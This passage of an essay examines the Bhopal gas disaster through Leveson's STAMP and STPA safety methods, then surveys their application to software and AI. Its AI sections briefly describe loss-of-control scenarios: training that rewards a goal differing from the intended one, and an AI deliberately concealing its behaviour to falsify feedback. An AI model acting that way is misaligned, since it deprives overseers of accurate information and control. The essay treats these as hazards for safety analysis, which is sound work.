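Risk analysts can reply that they already have methods for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several barriers. Kenneth Bloch applies one such method, layer of protection analysis, to Bhopal in his series for the Bhopal Medical Appeal. This method credits a safeguard only if it is independent of the others. At Bhopal, refrigeration and the transfer of contaminated MIC to the spare tank or the scrubber all depended on the pump that circulated the MIC. A pump failure would also let the tank warm up and set off the temperature alarm, so staff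 would have no separate warning of a reaction. Because the pump failed several times a year, Bloch gives these safeguards no credit.

Bloch then considers a leak of cooling water into the MIC, a different route from pipe washing, and predicts one accident in the first ten years of operation. He says most companies using the method would demand a far lower frequency, such as one in ten million years. His analysis weakens any claim that calculating risk must hide dependence between barriers. But engineers introduced the method only in 2001, and Bloch admits that such a detailed analysis of the plant was probably impossible without hindsight. The connection he found was also physical, so an engineer can see it on a drawing of the pipework, which would not show a budget cut.

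Leveson says there is no effective way to include management and organisational factors in these calculations, so analysts leave them out or make up a number. The invented example suggests a narrower criticism. A budget squeeze is easy to include in the mathematics, but an analyst has to know that it matters and find evidence for a figure such as 0.8. Leveson says an assessment of Bhopal would "most likely" have treated the failures as independent, but she does not cite one that did.

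She also criticizes these assessments for counting failures and tending to miss bad design. In an Air Force system she describes, an operator could open a second relief valve if the first one failed. An assessment correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. But the indicator light showed only that the first valve had power, not that it had opened. One day the first valve stayed shut, but the operator saw the light and did not open the second, and the system exploded.

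### Whether sabotage would change the argument

Leveson says her argument does not depend on how the water got in, and she is mostly right. Sabotage would replace event 1, but the refrigeration would still have been off and the public would still have had no useful warning. The writer in the Journal of Petroleum Technology believes the sabotage theory, but he also lists budget cuts, the plan to close the plant and the loss of the safeguards among the things that went wrong. He thinks different people disabled the safeguards at different times, and that possibly nobody knew they were all out of service.

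Sabotage would still remove an important part of Leveson's account, which connects the cost-cutting to the water in the tank through the missing slip blind, the absent maintenance worker and the abolished supervisor's post. If a saboteur used a hose, none of these let the water in. Cost-cutting would then help explain why the reaction became a disaster, but not how it started, except perhaps through the resentment it caused among workers. The remedies would also differ, since a slip blind does not stop somebody from attaching a hose directly to the tank.

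### Design flaws and later decline

Some of the defences were inadequate from the start. Union Carbide's investigators estimated that material left the tank at about 40,000 pounds (18 tonnes) an hour. According to CounterPunch, the Bhopal scrubber could neutralise at most 21,000 pounds an hour, while the emergency scrubber at Institute could handle 60,000. The MIC unit opened in 1980, before demand fell, so migration under pressure to cut losses cannot explain why the scrubber was too small.

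The two kinds of problem affected the same barriers:

| Barrier | Flaw in the original design | Later decline |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Nothing prevented staff from switching it off while the tanks held MIC | Off from June 1984 |
| Scrubber | Too small for a large release | On standby from 23 October 1984 |
| Flare | Too small for a large release | Out of service for pipe repairs |
| Water curtain | Too short to reach the top of the stack | No improvement after the 1982 audit |
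| Temperature alarm | No warning of a rapid rise | Threshold raised, or alarm disconnected |

Leveson mentions several of the design flaws, but she blurs the distinction between these and later deterioration when she attributes the accident to "degradation in the safety margin" over time. She also lists the water curtain among the defences that were inoperable that night, although its main problem was that it had always been too short.

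The design flaws do support her claim that the defences were not lost by coincidence. Ayres and Rohatgi say the designers did not anticipate a release anywhere near this size, which would explain why the scrubber, the flare and the water curtain were all inadequate. The three inadequacies shared a cause, but it was a planning mistake made before the plant opened.

How much the later decline mattered depends largely on the refrigeration. Ayres and Rohatgi think the MIC would have escaped even with the refrigeration running, though perhaps "somewhat slower". This is hard to reconcile with their own report that MIC can react with itself up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C, and with Union Carbide's finding that a colder tank would have allowed more time to act. The staff would still have needed to notice the reaction and have somewhere to send the liquid.

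### The responsibility of managers

Leveson writes that the plant became less safe "without any particular single decision to do so". Campaigners for the victims object to this kind of explanation because they can identify the decisions and who made them. Jayaprakash, in *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, calls it "absolutely criminal" to store MIC without refrigeration against the company's rules. In the full version of his article, published by CounterPunch, he says Mukund shut off the refrigeration in June 1984 and the scrubber in October, and then dismantled the flare for repairs.

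He also cites court testimony that Mukund's American predecessor, Warren Woomer, had decided in January 1982 to run the refrigeration only intermittently. The witness appeared for the defence, and it suited the Indian managers to place the decision before their time. But the witness supported his account with a technical note from January 1982 that the prosecution itself had submitted.

The managers had several warnings. In March 1983 a Bhopal lawyer, Shahnawaz Khan, sent the plant a legal notice about the danger to people living nearby, and Mukund replied that the allegation was "absolutely baseless". In September 1984 a Union Carbide safety team warned that a runaway reaction could occur in the MIC tanks at Institute, partly because staff paid less attention to tanks used for long storage. Within weeks, tank 610 at Bhopal was in the same situation. Jayaprakash says the company dealt with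 the problem at Institute within a month but did not alert Bhopal.

Leveson's sentence may mean that nobody decided to make the plant unsafe. That is probably true, though managers can still be responsible for ignoring a risk they knew about. It may instead mean that no individual decision was important, but her own account contradicts this. She says the operating manual required the refrigeration to run whenever the system contained MIC, and somebody decided to break that rule. Her account makes the second reading easier by naming none of the managers involved.

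She does not say they were innocent. She writes that blame is a legal or moral concept, not an engineering one, and that an investigation meant to prevent accidents should ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time. Others had already considered systemic factors while also criticizing managers. South Asia Citizens Wire's *India* (2014) republished a 1985 report by the Union Research Group in Bombay on the role of managerial practices in the disaster.

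Ayres and Rohatgi are even more reluctant than Leveson to assign blame. They accept that running the plant without refrigeration or a scrubber might count as negligence, but they worry that holding Union Carbide alone responsible would in effect clear everyone else, including the government. Madhya Pradesh had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories, and each inspector was supposed to visit more than 400 plants a year by public transport.

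The courts punished individuals, but less severely than prosecutors had first proposed. In December 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times, state officials still intended to charge Union Carbide's chairman and two senior Indian executives with culpable homicide, which could have meant life sentences. In 2010 a court sentenced Mukund and six others to two years in prison for negligence.

Leveson's slogan "blame is the enemy of safety" is harder to defend than her account of the decline. She plausibly argues that blame makes people less open with investigators, but the threat of punishment or damages can also make companies spend more on safety. Ayres and Rohatgi, who disliked the lawsuits, predicted that chemical companies would invest more in plant safety after Bhopal because their lawyers and insurers would insist on it.

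## STAMP and STPA: from explaining Bhopal to analysing software and AI

Leveson rejected event chains as a way to explain accidents. In her 2011 book, in the chapters after *Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering*, she presents an alternative called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, an accident happens when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits, which can occur even if every part works as its designers intended.

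### The three ideas in STAMP

A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that must hold for the system to stay safe. Leveson's constraint for Bhopal is that MIC must not come into contact with water. Engineers derive narrow constraints from broad ones. In a chemical reactor, for example, the temperature must stay below a certain level. If the designers cool the reactor with a condenser, water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst goes into the reactor. If a computer operates the valves, its software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open.

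The safety control structure is the hierarchy of people, organisations and devices that enforce these constraints. Each level sends commands to the one below and gets feedback from it. A regulator sets standards for a company and reads its incident reports, and an operator opens a valve and reads a gauge.

Every controller also needs a process model, a picture of what it controls. A thermostat needs little more than the current temperature and the desired one. A refinery manager needs to know how well staff maintain the safety equipment, how well trained they are and whether they follow safety rules. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. The captain of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge believed the doors were shut when he left the mooring. The software on the Mars Polar Lander registered sensor noise as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still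 descending.

Leveson keeps Rasmussen and Svedung's hierarchy, which runs from government down to staff, but replaces its event chains with loops of command and feedback. She adds a second hierarchy for designing and building the system. Operators have to know what the designers assumed, and designers have to learn how the system behaves in use.

In STAMP, an accident has no root cause. It happens because a control structure could not enforce a constraint, and migration toward high risk is the gradual decay of that structure. One form of decay is "asynchronous evolution", a term Leveson takes from the psychologist Jacques Leplat, in which one part of a system changes without matching changes in the rest. At Bhopal, for example, managers switched off the refrigeration but went on storing MIC.

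STAMP is less developed on the pressures that interested Rasmussen most. Leveson accepted that context strongly affects people's decisions, but wrote in 2011 that it was too early to classify these influences. Her model therefore gives an analyst detailed guidance on wrong commands and missing feedback, but much less on how budget pressure changes what managers are willing to do.

### The steps of STPA

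Leveson and her colleagues have built several methods on STAMP. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is for analysing an accident after it has happened. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is for finding hazards beforehand, preferably before a detailed design exists. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint.
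2. Draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback.
3. Take each command in turn and look for ways in which it could lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe one might have no effect.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, or give it when it causes a hazard. The controller may also give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Checking every command for all four makes it harder to overlook an unsafe one.

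*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop run by staff from MIT and Google, sorts loss scenarios into four classes: the controller has correct information but decides badly, the information is wrong or missing, the command does not arrive, or the command arrives but does not work. In the workshop's exercise, an engineer fails to return an online service to its previous version even though the new one is harming customers. One reason the workshop gives is a company culture that favours fast development. STPA can therefore include organisational pressure, but only if the analyst thinks of it.

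### Bhopal as an illustration

In her 2011 book, Leveson gives full STAMP analyses of other accidents but applies STAMP's terms to Bhopal in only a few sentences. The example here uses the facts of the case to illustrate the method and is not a published analysis.

The loss to prevent is death and injury around the plant. The hazard is stored MIC warm enough for a runaway reaction, so the constraint is that stored MIC must stay cold. This supplements Leveson's constraint about water, since cold MIC reacts more slowly.

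The controllers are the managers and operators who run the refrigeration. They control the tank, and their feedback comes from the temperature gauge, the alarm and the log. Their command to cool the tank can be unsafe in these ways:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The refrigeration is off while the tank holds MIC |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The system circulates MIC through a pump with leaking seals |
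| Given at the wrong time | Staff restart the cooling after the reaction has run away |
| Given for the wrong duration | Staff stop the cooling at the end of a production run, with MIC still in the tank |

The refrigeration was off from June 1984, so the first of these did happen. A former employee said it was turned off because the pump was leaking. If he was right, the plant would have needed a pump that didn't leak as well as an order to run the refrigeration.

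Several loss scenarios could explain why the tank stayed warm. Managers may have known the temperature and concluded that it was acceptable because months had passed without an accident. They also lost the feedback that might have corrected them, since somebody had raised the alarm threshold or disconnected the alarm, and staff had stopped logging the temperature. On the night of the disaster, an order to restart the cooling could have achieved little, because staff had drained the refrigerant.

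The same analysis applies one level up, with Union Carbide's head office as the controller and the Bhopal plant's management as what it controls. Head office committed two unsafe control actions. It demanded savings without saying which safety equipment had to keep running, though the evidence for this is thin, and it did not follow up its 1982 audit. Feedback also weakened, since no American advisers were based at Bhopal after 1982. Head office could probably see the savings more easily than their effect on the equipment.

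Leveson mentions a dispute over whether the Indian subsidiary received all the audit's findings and over who had to make sure the plant acted on them. Such unclear responsibility is common in accidents. Leplat describes a steelworks where a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it.

The illustration suggests different remedies from those suggested by the event chain that began with the missing slip blind. The plant could have installed an interlock to stop staff from switching off the refrigeration while a tank held MIC. Head office could have required every savings plan to list the safety equipment it affected, and made one person responsible for the audit. But anyone analysing Bhopal now knows which controls mattered, so the example does not prove that an STPA team would have found them in 1980.

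### Watching for migration

Leveson maintains that organisations can detect migration toward high risk with leading indicators, signs of rising risk that appear before an accident. Chemical companies often use leaks as a leading indicator. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk in the major process accidents of recent decades. Bhopal does not fit this claim well, because she reported in 2011 that leaks there were routine and that staff seldom investigated them.

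She proposes instead to monitor the assumptions that every safe design depends on. An STPA analysis records them, so an organisation can check periodically whether they still hold. She illustrates this with a CAST analysis of a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming a reactor with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed this liquid could not react with the catalyst, but it did, and the gas it produced raised the pressure. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded.

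The safety devices at Moerdijk worked as designed. Tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell plants. Leveson suggests that an indicator checking for changes in the catalyst could have controlled the risk.

At Bhopal, one assumption to monitor would have been that the refrigeration ran whenever the tanks held MIC. A check would have shown months before the leak that it was off, but the managers already knew that. An indicator would have helped only if it had reached somebody with the authority and a reason to overrule them. Nobody followed up the 1982 audit, which shows that reporting a problem did not ensure action.

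### Comparisons with older methods

The usual method in the chemical industry is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design looking for deviations, such as no flow in a pipe. Leveson says there have been very few scientific comparisons between HAZOP and STPA. Many of the published ones used simple examples or STPA teams with little experience.

She considers the best comparison to be the one by Jamal and others (2022), which covers the system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant started up, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out. The team had missed one of the factors, the need for a gas supply valve to close when a reactor called the methanator shut down.

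A separate team, unaware of the fire, then applied STPA using only information available before the plant started. This team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the changes needed to prevent it.

This is good evidence that STPA can find design flaws that a competent HAZOP misses, but weaker evidence that STPA is better in general. The researchers chose a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something important, so HAZOP could not have done well on that point. The study covers one system, and Leveson gives no total for the STPA recommendations to compare with the 436 actions. The researchers also appear to include John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson.

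Thomas and colleagues report that STPA took 26 hours of engineers' time to find seven critical flaws in a software design that Google had already approved for release. They say the work prevented a major outage for all users in a region. No other team examined the design with a different method, so this is evidence that STPA can be quick and useful, but not that it is quicker than the alternatives.

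### Why reliable software can be unsafe

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a component will meet its specification over time under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but safety depends on what the valve is connected to and what happens when it opens. If the specification requires a dangerous action, a more reliable component will perform it more consistently.

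This applies especially to software, which does not wear out. It usually contributes to accidents by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 but flew a different trajectory. One of the software's assumptions no longer held, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch.

No computer is needed for the same problem to arise. The water curtain at Bhopal would have been too short even in perfect condition.

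Leveson goes further and claims that making software more reliable will have "only minimal impact on safety". She supports this with research showing that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements. Ordinary mistakes matter too, as in her own example of a Milstar satellite lost because of a typing error in the launch vehicle's data. Several groups were responsible for testing, and each thought another had tested the software with the actual data. Leveson argues that better control over testing would have caught the error, but so would better checking of the data.

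### Applications to AI

Leveson says little about AI in these works. In her 2026 paper, she says that bringing AI into process control "will exacerbate all of these problems", meaning the difficulties operators face when they supervise automation instead of running equipment directly, but she does not develop the point. Her slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) link new causes of losses to software and autonomy more generally.

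Others have applied her ideas to AI more directly. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines an AI system as including the people and institutions around the technology. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made a similar argument after attending a STAMP workshop at MIT. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), he thinks "AI safety" wrongly treats the technology as a whole system when it is only a component of one. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) examined how easily analysts could use STPA on AI systems.

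This follows from Leveson's view that a component is not safe or unsafe by itself. A component's properties still matter. MIC was only one component of the plant at Bhopal, but a less toxic chemical would have made every other failure less serious.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observes that the safety policies of the leading AI companies mention workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method for finding hazards. He applies STPA to a written scenario in which a company uses an AI agent for its own research, and concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. His analysis treats the company as the system and includes decisions by its staff as well as software. It covers only the period when the agent is in use, not earlier decisions about how to develop and test it. The paper demonstrates STPA on one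 scenario and does not measure how many hazards it finds that other methods do not.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled a table of ways people could lose control of an AI system. They considered each part of a control loop in which a human is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. For example, the human's process model might be wrong because training rewarded a slightly different goal from the intended one and the tests could not distinguish the two. The AI might also act faster than a person can respond.

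Some of their scenarios concern organisational pressure. A company may refuse to shut down a system because it depends on the revenue. People may also take a period without accidents as proof that safeguards are unnecessary, and relax them. This is the complacency that Marais and Leveson described at NASA. In a short section on gradual decline, Barrett and colleagues follow Leveson and recommend regular audits and closer control over changes.

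They do not analyse the managers and regulators above the human controller, except to note that these can fail to set adequate constraints. They tested the table only on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats. Their paper therefore explains how drift could happen around an AI system, but gives no evidence that it has happened at any company.

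An AI system may also falsify the feedback deliberately by concealing its behaviour, unlike the unreliable gauges at Bhopal. Barrett and colleagues point out that STPA already deals with organisations of people, who can also deceive, though they accept that deception by an AI could differ in speed and scale. They leave open whether the method would work for an AI far more capable than people. If nobody can control such a system, there is no adequate control structure to draw, but they argue that discovering this would still be useful because it would be a reason not to build the system.

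Other work differs in how much of the organisation it covers. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and concentrates on the technical system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses STPA to map the control structure formed by the institutions that govern AI.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) concentrate on tests just before release and neglect decisions made during development. They also suggest that a safe organisation may matter more as systems become more capable. They do not use STPA, but a STAMP analysis could address both points if it included the hierarchy for development as well as the one for operation.

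### Language models as analysts

STPA is laborious, so engineers have begun to use language models to do part of it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes software for this purpose. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) asks whether such help could create blind spots that build up unnoticed until an accident.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that drafts STPA analyses and then applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found included a model citing a safety standard that does not exist and an engineer sending out a report with unresolved errors. They derived 29 rules from the hazards. Of these, 21 govern what the tool writes and eight govern the process around it, such as recording every call to the model.

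They then had the tool analyse its own design to see whether it would arrive at the same rules. A pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight process rules, while a weaker pair recovered 12 writing rules and three process rules. On 20 adversarial test prompts, the writing rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, but general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest did not improve it. The researchers also report that an apparent jump to full coverage of the rules in an early test disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed conditions.

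The study covers the tool and the engineer using it, but not the pressures on the engineer's company. The engineer can override the block on sending out a faulty report by giving a written reason. Under tight deadlines, overriding it could become routine, much as switching off a safeguard did at Bhopal, although the written reasons would at least make the habit visible.

The tool also enforces a narrower kind of completeness than Leveson's argument requires. It makes the model check every command in the control structure for all four kinds of unsafe control action, but the model draws up that structure itself. If the model listed Bhopal's operators and managers but left out Union Carbide's head office, the tool could fill in every entry and still miss both the demand for savings and the neglected audit.
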